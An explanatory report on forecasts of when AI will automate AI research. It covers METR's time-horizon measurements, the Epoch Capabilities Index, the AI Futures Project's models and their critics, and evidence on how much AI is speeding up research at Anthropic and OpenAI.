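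METR's November tests also suggest that progress on checkable tasks doesn't carry over fully to tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation could meet METR's bar without being useful. The ratings show improvement, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

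### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Adding harder tests is easier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale for results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 percent. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. When every leading model scores near 100 percent on an old benchmark, harder benchmarks can still show differences between them.

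In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of the earlier trend. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and a five-point gain would take about four months at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record later that month.

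The index has no natural unit, so a score of 174 doesn't correspond to any amount of work. Forecasters can translate scores into time horizons by comparing models that have both measurements. If the index rises 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles every 131 days, five points correspond to about one doubling. The translation would fill the gaps in METR's chart, but it assumes that the relationship continues beyond the tasks METR has measured, which is also one of the weaknesses in Naam's comparison.

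A record score also doesn't guarantee usable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Learning or wider training

A rising score could mean that models are getting better at unfamiliar problems, or that developers are training them on more kinds of problem. *How to game the METR plot* favours the second explanation, because many of the tasks in the range that mattered most at the time were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train models to do. A company could buy more practice problems of this kind from outside suppliers. That range then contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would have raised a model's horizon considerably.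 The essay doesn't accuse companies of training for the chart, since they have commercial reasons to want the same skills.

The similar trends METR found in other fields count somewhat against this explanation, but companies have also broadened their training. The time horizon and the ECI both began rising faster around 2024, but their agreement doesn't rule out this explanation either, because both consist mainly of tests with checkable answers, which are the easiest to use for reinforcement learning. We would expect the weaker results on judgement if training coverage matters a great deal, but they could also mean that models learn judgement more slowly.

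Long tasks require some learning. METR describes a typical one as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. To finish a week of such work, a model has to discover how the system behaves and use what it finds. But each of METR's six runs of a task starts afresh, so a model can't use what it learned in the first five to do the sixth faster or better. An employee who repeated a task six times would normally improve, and neither the time horizon nor the ECI measures whether a model would.

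## Models of AI automating its own research

Extrapolating a time horizon or a benchmark score assumes that AI companies will keep improving their models at roughly the recent rate. That rate could rise if AI takes over some of the research. Several groups have built mathematical models of this possibility, and some of the published forecasts that put transformative AI soonest come from these models.

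### The feedback loop

AI research is a cycle. A researcher has an idea, an engineer writes code to test it, the company's chips run the experiment, and the researcher uses the result to choose the next experiment. If AI does the coding, the company completes more cycles in a year and builds a better model sooner. That model can do more of the work, perhaps including choosing the experiments, and the cycle speeds up again.

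The work AI can't do limits the gain. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the work speeds up by this factor, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 95 percent makes the work 20 times as fast.

Experiments are another limit, because they need computing power. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six weeks of coding and four of waiting for experiments to run. Even instant coding would only cut it to four weeks. Discoveries also tend to get harder, because researchers make the easy ones first. A team that becomes twice as productive will make faster progress for a while, but each later advance will take more effort.

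### Three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its current model in December 2025. The model runs many simulations, drawing each input at random from a range a forecaster considers plausible. Some inputs come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

The first stage is the automation of coding. The model defines an automated coder (AC) as AI that, using 5 percent of a company's computing power, could do as much coding as all its programmers could without AI. To forecast when the AC will arrive, the December version starts from METR's time-horizon trend at 80 percent success and the forecaster's guess at the horizon an AC would need. The model then adjusts the trend. Growth in chips, staff and investment may slow, which would delay the AC, while AI assistance with research would bring it forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also require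 less additional effective compute than the last.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. In August 2026 Lifland assumed that a company's best researcher gets about four times as much as its median one. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research as a whole, how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves as effective compute grows. The estimate of this rate of improvement draws on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's taste using 1 percent of the company's computing power.

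In the third stage, AI does all the research. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas become harder to find, and the model calculates which effect is stronger. With Lifland's December inputs, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last in 38 percent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the one before, but progress would continue because companies keep adding chips.

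Some simulations therefore went within months from SAR to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. In others, the acceleration faded until companies had more computing power. Lifland's model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within a year and 43 percent within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing.

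Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts with an estimate of how much software progress would immediately speed up once AI can do all AI research. Its estimates range from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The AI Futures Project instead derives the speed-up from coding, research taste and computing power.

The AI Futures Model has only a rough formula for converting skill at AI research into general ability. It also has no separate input for continual learning or for generalising beyond training data. A forecaster who expects these abilities to arrive late has to account for that by changing another input, such as the horizon an AC needs, or by adjusting the final date.

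### Forecasts from December to August

The table gives the authors' own median dates for the AC, not the model's output. Brendan Halstead first published a forecast in August.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December dates were later than those published with *AI 2027*, mainly because the new model gave AI assistance a smaller effect before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. METR had released its new task suite and measured several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. The update gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, slightly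 before the date in the December post.

Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an AC would need at 80 percent success from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, roughly a third of the total change in his date. The change did not follow from any measurement. Opus 4.6's own 80 percent horizon was only about 70 minutes, so Kokotajlo was reinterpreting the measurements as well as adding new ones.

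Evidence from outside the model pointed the same way. By early February, Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also stood by their forecasts that AI research would be automated sooner than the project predicted. The project's forecasters gave these views a little weight, but noted that many other researchers expected later dates.

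In August Lifland and colleagues changed how the model estimates when the AC will arrive, and the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo accepted the new model's output but moved the date a month earlier, because events were keeping up fairly well with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75 percent. As in December, Lifland chose a later date than the model's because of unknown mistakes and data shortages. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60 percent.

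The authors' median forecasts in August were only about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles differed by decades. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an AC by April 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

### From one anchor to three

The December model relied on time horizons, which left two large questions open, one of them being how long a horizon an AC needs. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80 percent success would be enough or whether an AC would need a 100-year horizon. Those answers are about ten doublings apart, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

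The other was whether each doubling is easier than the last. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a plain exponential and kept everything else the same, the December model's date for the AC moved five years later, to 2034. The main reason given for expecting acceleration is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. We can infer little from this about how soon the acceleration should become visible.

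In August the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating the effective compute an AC needs, bringing the total to three. It calls these methods anchors. The model produces a forecast from each anchor, and each author decides how to weight them.

- **Time horizon:** extend METR's trend to the horizon an AC is thought to need. This is easier to measure than uplift, but the threshold is very uncertain.
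- **Coding uplift:** estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and how quickly that effect is growing. The authors prefer this anchor because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an AC would provide.
- **Revenue:** relate the leading AI developer's income to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then guess what income it would have when the AC arrives.

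Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so the model's assumed gain of 15 points a year implied tenfold revenue growth every year. The model used a current growth rate of five to seven times a year, with growth expected to slow soon. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but further removed from coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of for research.

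The December paper had included a simpler forecast based on extrapolating revenue. Leading AI companies were then earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The paper gave this calculation a little weight, although every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off.

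The three anchors gave similar dates for the AC, which surprised the authors and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is some evidence for the dates, but less than three separate studies would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors and used the same projections of computing power and research progress. If those projections are too fast, all three dates will be too early. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing the uplift inputs.

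### The uplift calculation

Anyone can do the simplified version by hand. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If U₀ is today's uplift, U is the uplift an AC would provide, and D is the time (uplift − 1) takes to double, then:

time to AC = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, an AC threshold of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1). That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, so uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

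All three numbers are uncertain. For present uplift, Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, and METR thought its results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high end was 4x, the average that employees reported in an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026.

The estimate of the doubling time also comes mainly from reports by Anthropic's employees. In an earlier survey, they had reported an uplift of 1.25x from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The newer figure, 4x, was for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally less than six months after that release and announced a little later, at seven months. (Uplift − 1) had therefore risen from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about two months. This was adjusted to 3.5 months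 because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought progress was slower.

Kokotajlo argues that employees' exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time as long as it doesn't grow. But the 1.25x from one survey was a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the 4x from the other was a geometric mean. The increase therefore reflects changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the replies, as well as growth in uplift.

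The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| AC threshold 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
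| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | early 2030 |

If the present uplift is 1.2x, (uplift − 1) starts at 0.2 and has to grow 95-fold for uplift to reach the 20x threshold. This starting value is a fifth of Kokotajlo's, but it delays the AC by only a year because each halving of the starting value adds one doubling. Raising the threshold to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect because it applies to every doubling. If the doubling time is actually ten months, the wait is twice as long.

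The simple calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, whereas in the full model it shrinks as the AC approaches. In the full model, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling slightly above 100 percent, so AI eventually takes over all the tasks instead of only getting closer to that point.

### METR's smaller model

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by METR in February 2026, assumes the opposite, that AI never automates all of AI research. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and Kwa built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

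Kwa mainly objected to the larger model's sensitivity to time horizons. Changing a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, could move the AC's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter well. He suggested using more direct measures, such as uplift, and the AI Futures Project did so six months later.

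Kwa's model uses this equation for how quickly researchers improve software efficiency, S:

rate of improvement = [L / (1 − f)]ᵅ × Cᶻ × S¹⁻ᵝ

L is the number of human researchers, f the share of research tasks AI can do, and C the computing power. Dividing L by 1 − f represents people concentrating on the tasks AI can't do. The exponents α and z set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Better software and more chips increase effective compute, which raises f and speeds up the next round of research.

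The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as today. Kwa deliberately left out accelerating time horizons, complete automation and superhuman research taste, and including any of them could make the date earlier. Correcting a simplification about how easily computing power can replace labour could make it later.

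The model also supports the AI Futures Project's decision to extrapolate uplift minus 1. Under Amdahl's law, uplift is 1/(1 − f), so:

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

Kwa assumes that f, the fraction of tasks automated, follows a logistic curve as effective compute grows. The ratio of automated to unautomated tasks then doubles each time effective compute increases by a certain factor. If effective compute grows steadily, the ratio has a constant doubling time, as in Kokotajlo's calculation.

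The two models differ in how fast this happens. Kwa's range of inputs implies that effective compute has to grow between 2.8-fold and 18-fold for each doubling of (uplift − 1). He starts with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency growing fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, each doubling takes between about 5 and 14 months. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is at the fast end of that range. If each doubling took about 14 months and Kokotajlo's other two inputs stayed the same, the AC would arrive in mid-2031.

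Kwa's 2032 date is also for a harder milestone, the automation of 99 percent of all AI research. By Amdahl's law, that would make the research 100 times as fast, while Kokotajlo's milestone is a 20-fold speedup in coding alone. The two forecasts therefore differ partly because they are for different milestones.

Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. In his model, a later date requires both slow automation and rapidly diminishing returns. But a wall is a large exception. Kwa means something like slower growth in chips and staff around 2030, with no new designs and nothing else worth scaling up. People who think current methods lack an essential ability expect something similar. His model can't show that these sceptics are wrong, because it assumes that a large enough increase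 in effective compute will automate almost any given share of research.

Kwa also can't test the model properly against the past, because AI did very little of the research before 2025. He took the inputs from other models and from asking around, so the 2032 date isn't fully independent of the forecasts it appears to support.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. That earlier model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do everything a company's best programmer can, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a somewhat stronger milestone than the AC. In one version of the model, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling could take 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes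 infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at an hour or a nanosecond. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, although one of its own forecasters thought AI tools had sped up the relevant part of the work by only 3 to 30 percent. A second version of the model appeared to use a curve fitted to benchmark results, but the program actually used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal then drew six curves that could each be defended as a fit to the time-horizon data. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from under a year away to ten years away, or never.

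AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points. A bug had caused the poor fit to past research speeds, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. All the corrections combined, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, moved the median in Lifland's time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent. The project paid each critic $500 and agreed that many different curves fit the data.

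They kept the accelerating curve. They admitted their original case for it was underdeveloped, but said they should have given it more weight than the 45 percent they had. Besides the argument about infinite horizons, they argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones, so later doublings should come more easily. This is plausible for very long tasks, but less informative about the tasks lasting hours or weeks that matter for the next few years.

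The December 2025 model moved the dates later still, putting the superhuman coder in December 2031 with median inputs, compared with January 2027 in the accelerating version of the old model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI assistance before full automation. The old model had not properly allowed for improvements becoming harder to find. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need and projecting slower growth in chips and staff each added a year. The remaining year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons.

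### What a model adds to judgement

titotal's broader objection was that people shouldn't base important decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or successful tests against data. Precise dates, in titotal's view, make people overconfident, and plans should work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades, is making an assumption about AI even if they never think about it. The authors' case for modelling is that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

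Their own record gives some support to both sides. In April 2025 Lifland's model gave dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he suspected unknown errors and chose 2030. The corrected model later gave almost the same date. Kokotajlo, by contrast, mostly deferred to the new model in December 2025, though it gave later dates than his intuition that events would run a year or two behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By August his forecast for the AC had moved to November 2027, less than a year behind the scenario.

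A model can show which guessed inputs matter, though it can't make them more accurate. Once the forecasters knew that the date depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend, they had a reason to look for a better trend to extrapolate. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would prefer to use coding uplift if the data existed, and the project did so eight months later. Someone who disagrees with the 2028 date from the uplift calculation can say which of its three numbers they think is wrong and work out how much changing it would move the date.

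A model also makes predictions that others can check before the milestone arrives. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration implied by METR's latest estimates, and they moved their SAR forecasts to 2027. If they had said in August only that automated research was probably a few years away, their error would have been much harder to detect.

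## Measurements of how far AI already speeds up AI research

Until November 2026, most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research came from employees of AI companies describing their own work. METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside estimate based on Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and its researchers guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Several forecasters moved their dates by a year or more because of that guess, although Anthropic has kept most of the evidence for it private.

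### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic provided, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power used in each area of training, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

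*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The main published measurement is METR's, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

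Including unreleased models changed this result. Mowshowitz writes that with released models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise hadn't changed. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation, and they raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7x to 1.9x.

The choice of analysis made a larger difference. Other ways of handling the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gave 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. METR settled on about 2x but would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum.

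The 80 percent figure is harder to assess. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

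Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a more detailed confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

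### Why 1.7x overall is a large claim

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combined METR's two figures into one estimate that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This is about 1x plus 80 percent of the increase from 1x to 1.9x.

A 1.7x speed-up of overall progress is a much larger claim than saying that each employee works 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because of better software and because of more training compute, and faster researchers only help with the software. Let w be the share of past progress that came from software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

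overall speed-up = w × (software speed-up) + (1 − w)

If software accounted for half to two thirds of past progress, it would have to improve 2 to 2.4 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

Software progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which Cotra's simple model treats as just as important as labour:

software speed-up = √(L × C)

L is how many times faster the researchers work, and C is the computing power they have for experiments, relative to its old trend. If C is 1, L has to be between about 4 and 6 for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Making every employee 1.7 times as fast would make software progress √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast, and overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

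Cotra estimates that L has to be roughly 4 to 9 to double overall progress. She thinks the figure needed today may be about 10, because months of faster progress have used up the easier improvements. An L of 10 means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to each other. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". It is different from giving each researcher nine new colleagues, who would get in each other's way.

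Anthropic's employees do report figures this high. In informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji, the reported speed-up reached 12x in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier survey of people's AI use, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value, because people may use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. Finishing those tasks much faster adds little value. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

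Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply researchers are more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

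### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) estimates that in October, researchers' AI agents completed without help 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for inference, which means running a finished model.

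By Amdahl's law, automating 46 percent of the work would make it 1.85 times as fast. This estimate assumes that the tasks are typical of all research and that people spend no time checking the results. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and longer tasks still need supervision. In OpenAI's September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

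Use of the agents has grown faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. By August, agents were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, though high-level planning made up a tiny part of their output. The number of experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but their computing power had grown too. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

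OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Researchers can more easily imagine losing four colleagues out of ten than working "12 times as fast".

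### The November revision

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of SAR arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. In his version of the model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more in November was less than 4 percent. The group estimates that a speed-up of that size is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

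Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a new date.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report, assuming exponential growth | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
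| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming better software alone can keep progress accelerating | during 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method has the advantage of not assuming further acceleration. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, it will match that of the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

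The last method gives the earliest date, but it relies on a model that gave less than a 4 percent chance to what has apparently happened. Either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong. Filtering the simulations assumes the first, because it keeps the few runs that match the new figure and uses them to forecast the following months. The forecasters recognise that the model may be wrong and looked for the fault, but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the remaining simulations reached SAR later, because progress in them was accelerating less.

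The methods are also less independent than they appear in the table, because METR's estimate was the biggest influence on the forecasts. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3x. If 80 percent of that speedup came from AI, AI's contribution would be about 1.24x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x this year, so a result at the low end would not be very surprising.

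The group's forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. They expect SAR during 2027, so to meet that date AI would have to go from being the best AI researcher to being the best at almost everything within months.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, argued less than three weeks after METR's report that people were reading too much into the findings.

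One objection is that the acceleration could have come from faster growth in the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but did not rule this out. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the computing power for experiments, relative to its trend, would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic also had good reason to increase this computing power, since more productive researchers can make better use of experiments.

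In Cotra's formula, if C is 2, the researchers' own speed-up only has to be half as large to produce the same progress, so the 4x to 9x needed for a doubling becomes 2x to 4.5x, which is still large but far below 12x. One reply is that if Anthropic gave researchers more computing power because AI had made them more productive, AI was still the underlying cause. This is a reasonable account of the past year but less helpful for forecasting, because chips cost money and a company can't keep diverting them from other uses.

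Tadepalli also argues that the speed-ups needed to explain METR's result are implausible. In the earlier explainer, a 7x speed-up per researcher was enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. But if AI sped researchers up that much, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

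The 98 percent figure follows from assuming that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Making everyone seven times as fast then has the same effect as having 49 times as many people, so a company with such AI could keep one researcher in 49 and do as well as the full team would without it. The same rule applied to OpenAI's survey gives a speed-up of only about 1.3x. A team that loses 40 percent of its staff keeps √0.6, or 77 percent, of its output, so AI that makes up for the loss must make the remaining staff 1/0.77 times as fast. According to Tadepalli, such a speed-up would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

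OpenAI's question, however, compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 2x, close to Kwa's lower bound. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably above 1.3x, but not by much. Anthropic's researchers might also be getting more out of AI than OpenAI's, though a gap between 2x and 12x would be hard to explain when the companies' best public models are about equally good.

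Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects, 1.24x from experiments and 1.11x from faster researchers, gives a speed-up of about 1.4x. This is well below METR's 1.9x, but it matches the estimate METR got when it included every developer's models. Tadepalli's account therefore fits the published data if the broader comparison is better. METR saw detailed internal data before giving its 80 percent figure and may have had good reasons to reject this account, but Anthropic redacted them.

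Tadepalli also sees Google DeepMind's recent progress as evidence against a large effect. Many people thought DeepMind had fallen behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research, yet its new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, have done very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli argues that if better internal models mattered so much, DeepMind should have struggled more to catch up, but concedes that its own internal models are probably still behind.

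The most important objection to an early date for TED-AI is that things such as a shortage of data will slow progress in other fields, even if AI research is automated. People who expect transformative AI to take decades often make this objection while accepting that AI research may be automated soon. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its report has no evidence on whether other fields would be held up. Kokotajlo may be right that the missing abilities would follow soon after SAR, but he thought so before the report, and nothing in it makes his view more likely. The evidence for SAR in 2027 is therefore better than the evidence for TED-AI before 2028.

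### Naam and diminishing returns

Ramez Naam's September 2026 essay *Where's the intelligence explosion?* argues that AI research has diminishing returns. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, AI can do more and more of the research without speeding up progress very much.

Suppose, for illustration, that every fourfold gain in software efficiency makes further gains twice as hard to find. If efficiency rises fivefold in a year, research effort has to grow 2.2-fold to maintain that pace. At twice the pace, efficiency rises 25-fold in a year and research effort has to grow fivefold. No company can hire people that quickly, so AI would have to supply most of the increase.

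Cotra and the AI Futures Project both accept that ideas get harder to find and include this in their calculations, but they disagree with Naam about whether AI's contribution is growing fast enough to outweigh it. Naam was already sceptical of a sudden take-off in early 2014, when he wrote *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. Hertling (2014) replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* that the question resembles Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

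METR's report is the best available reply to Naam's September essay, although it wasn't written as one. Anthropic appears to have kept up a faster pace for about a year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. If returns were diminishing very steeply, the pace should have started to fall unless something else compensated. More computing power for experiments could have compensated, so Tadepalli's first objection also matters for Naam's argument.

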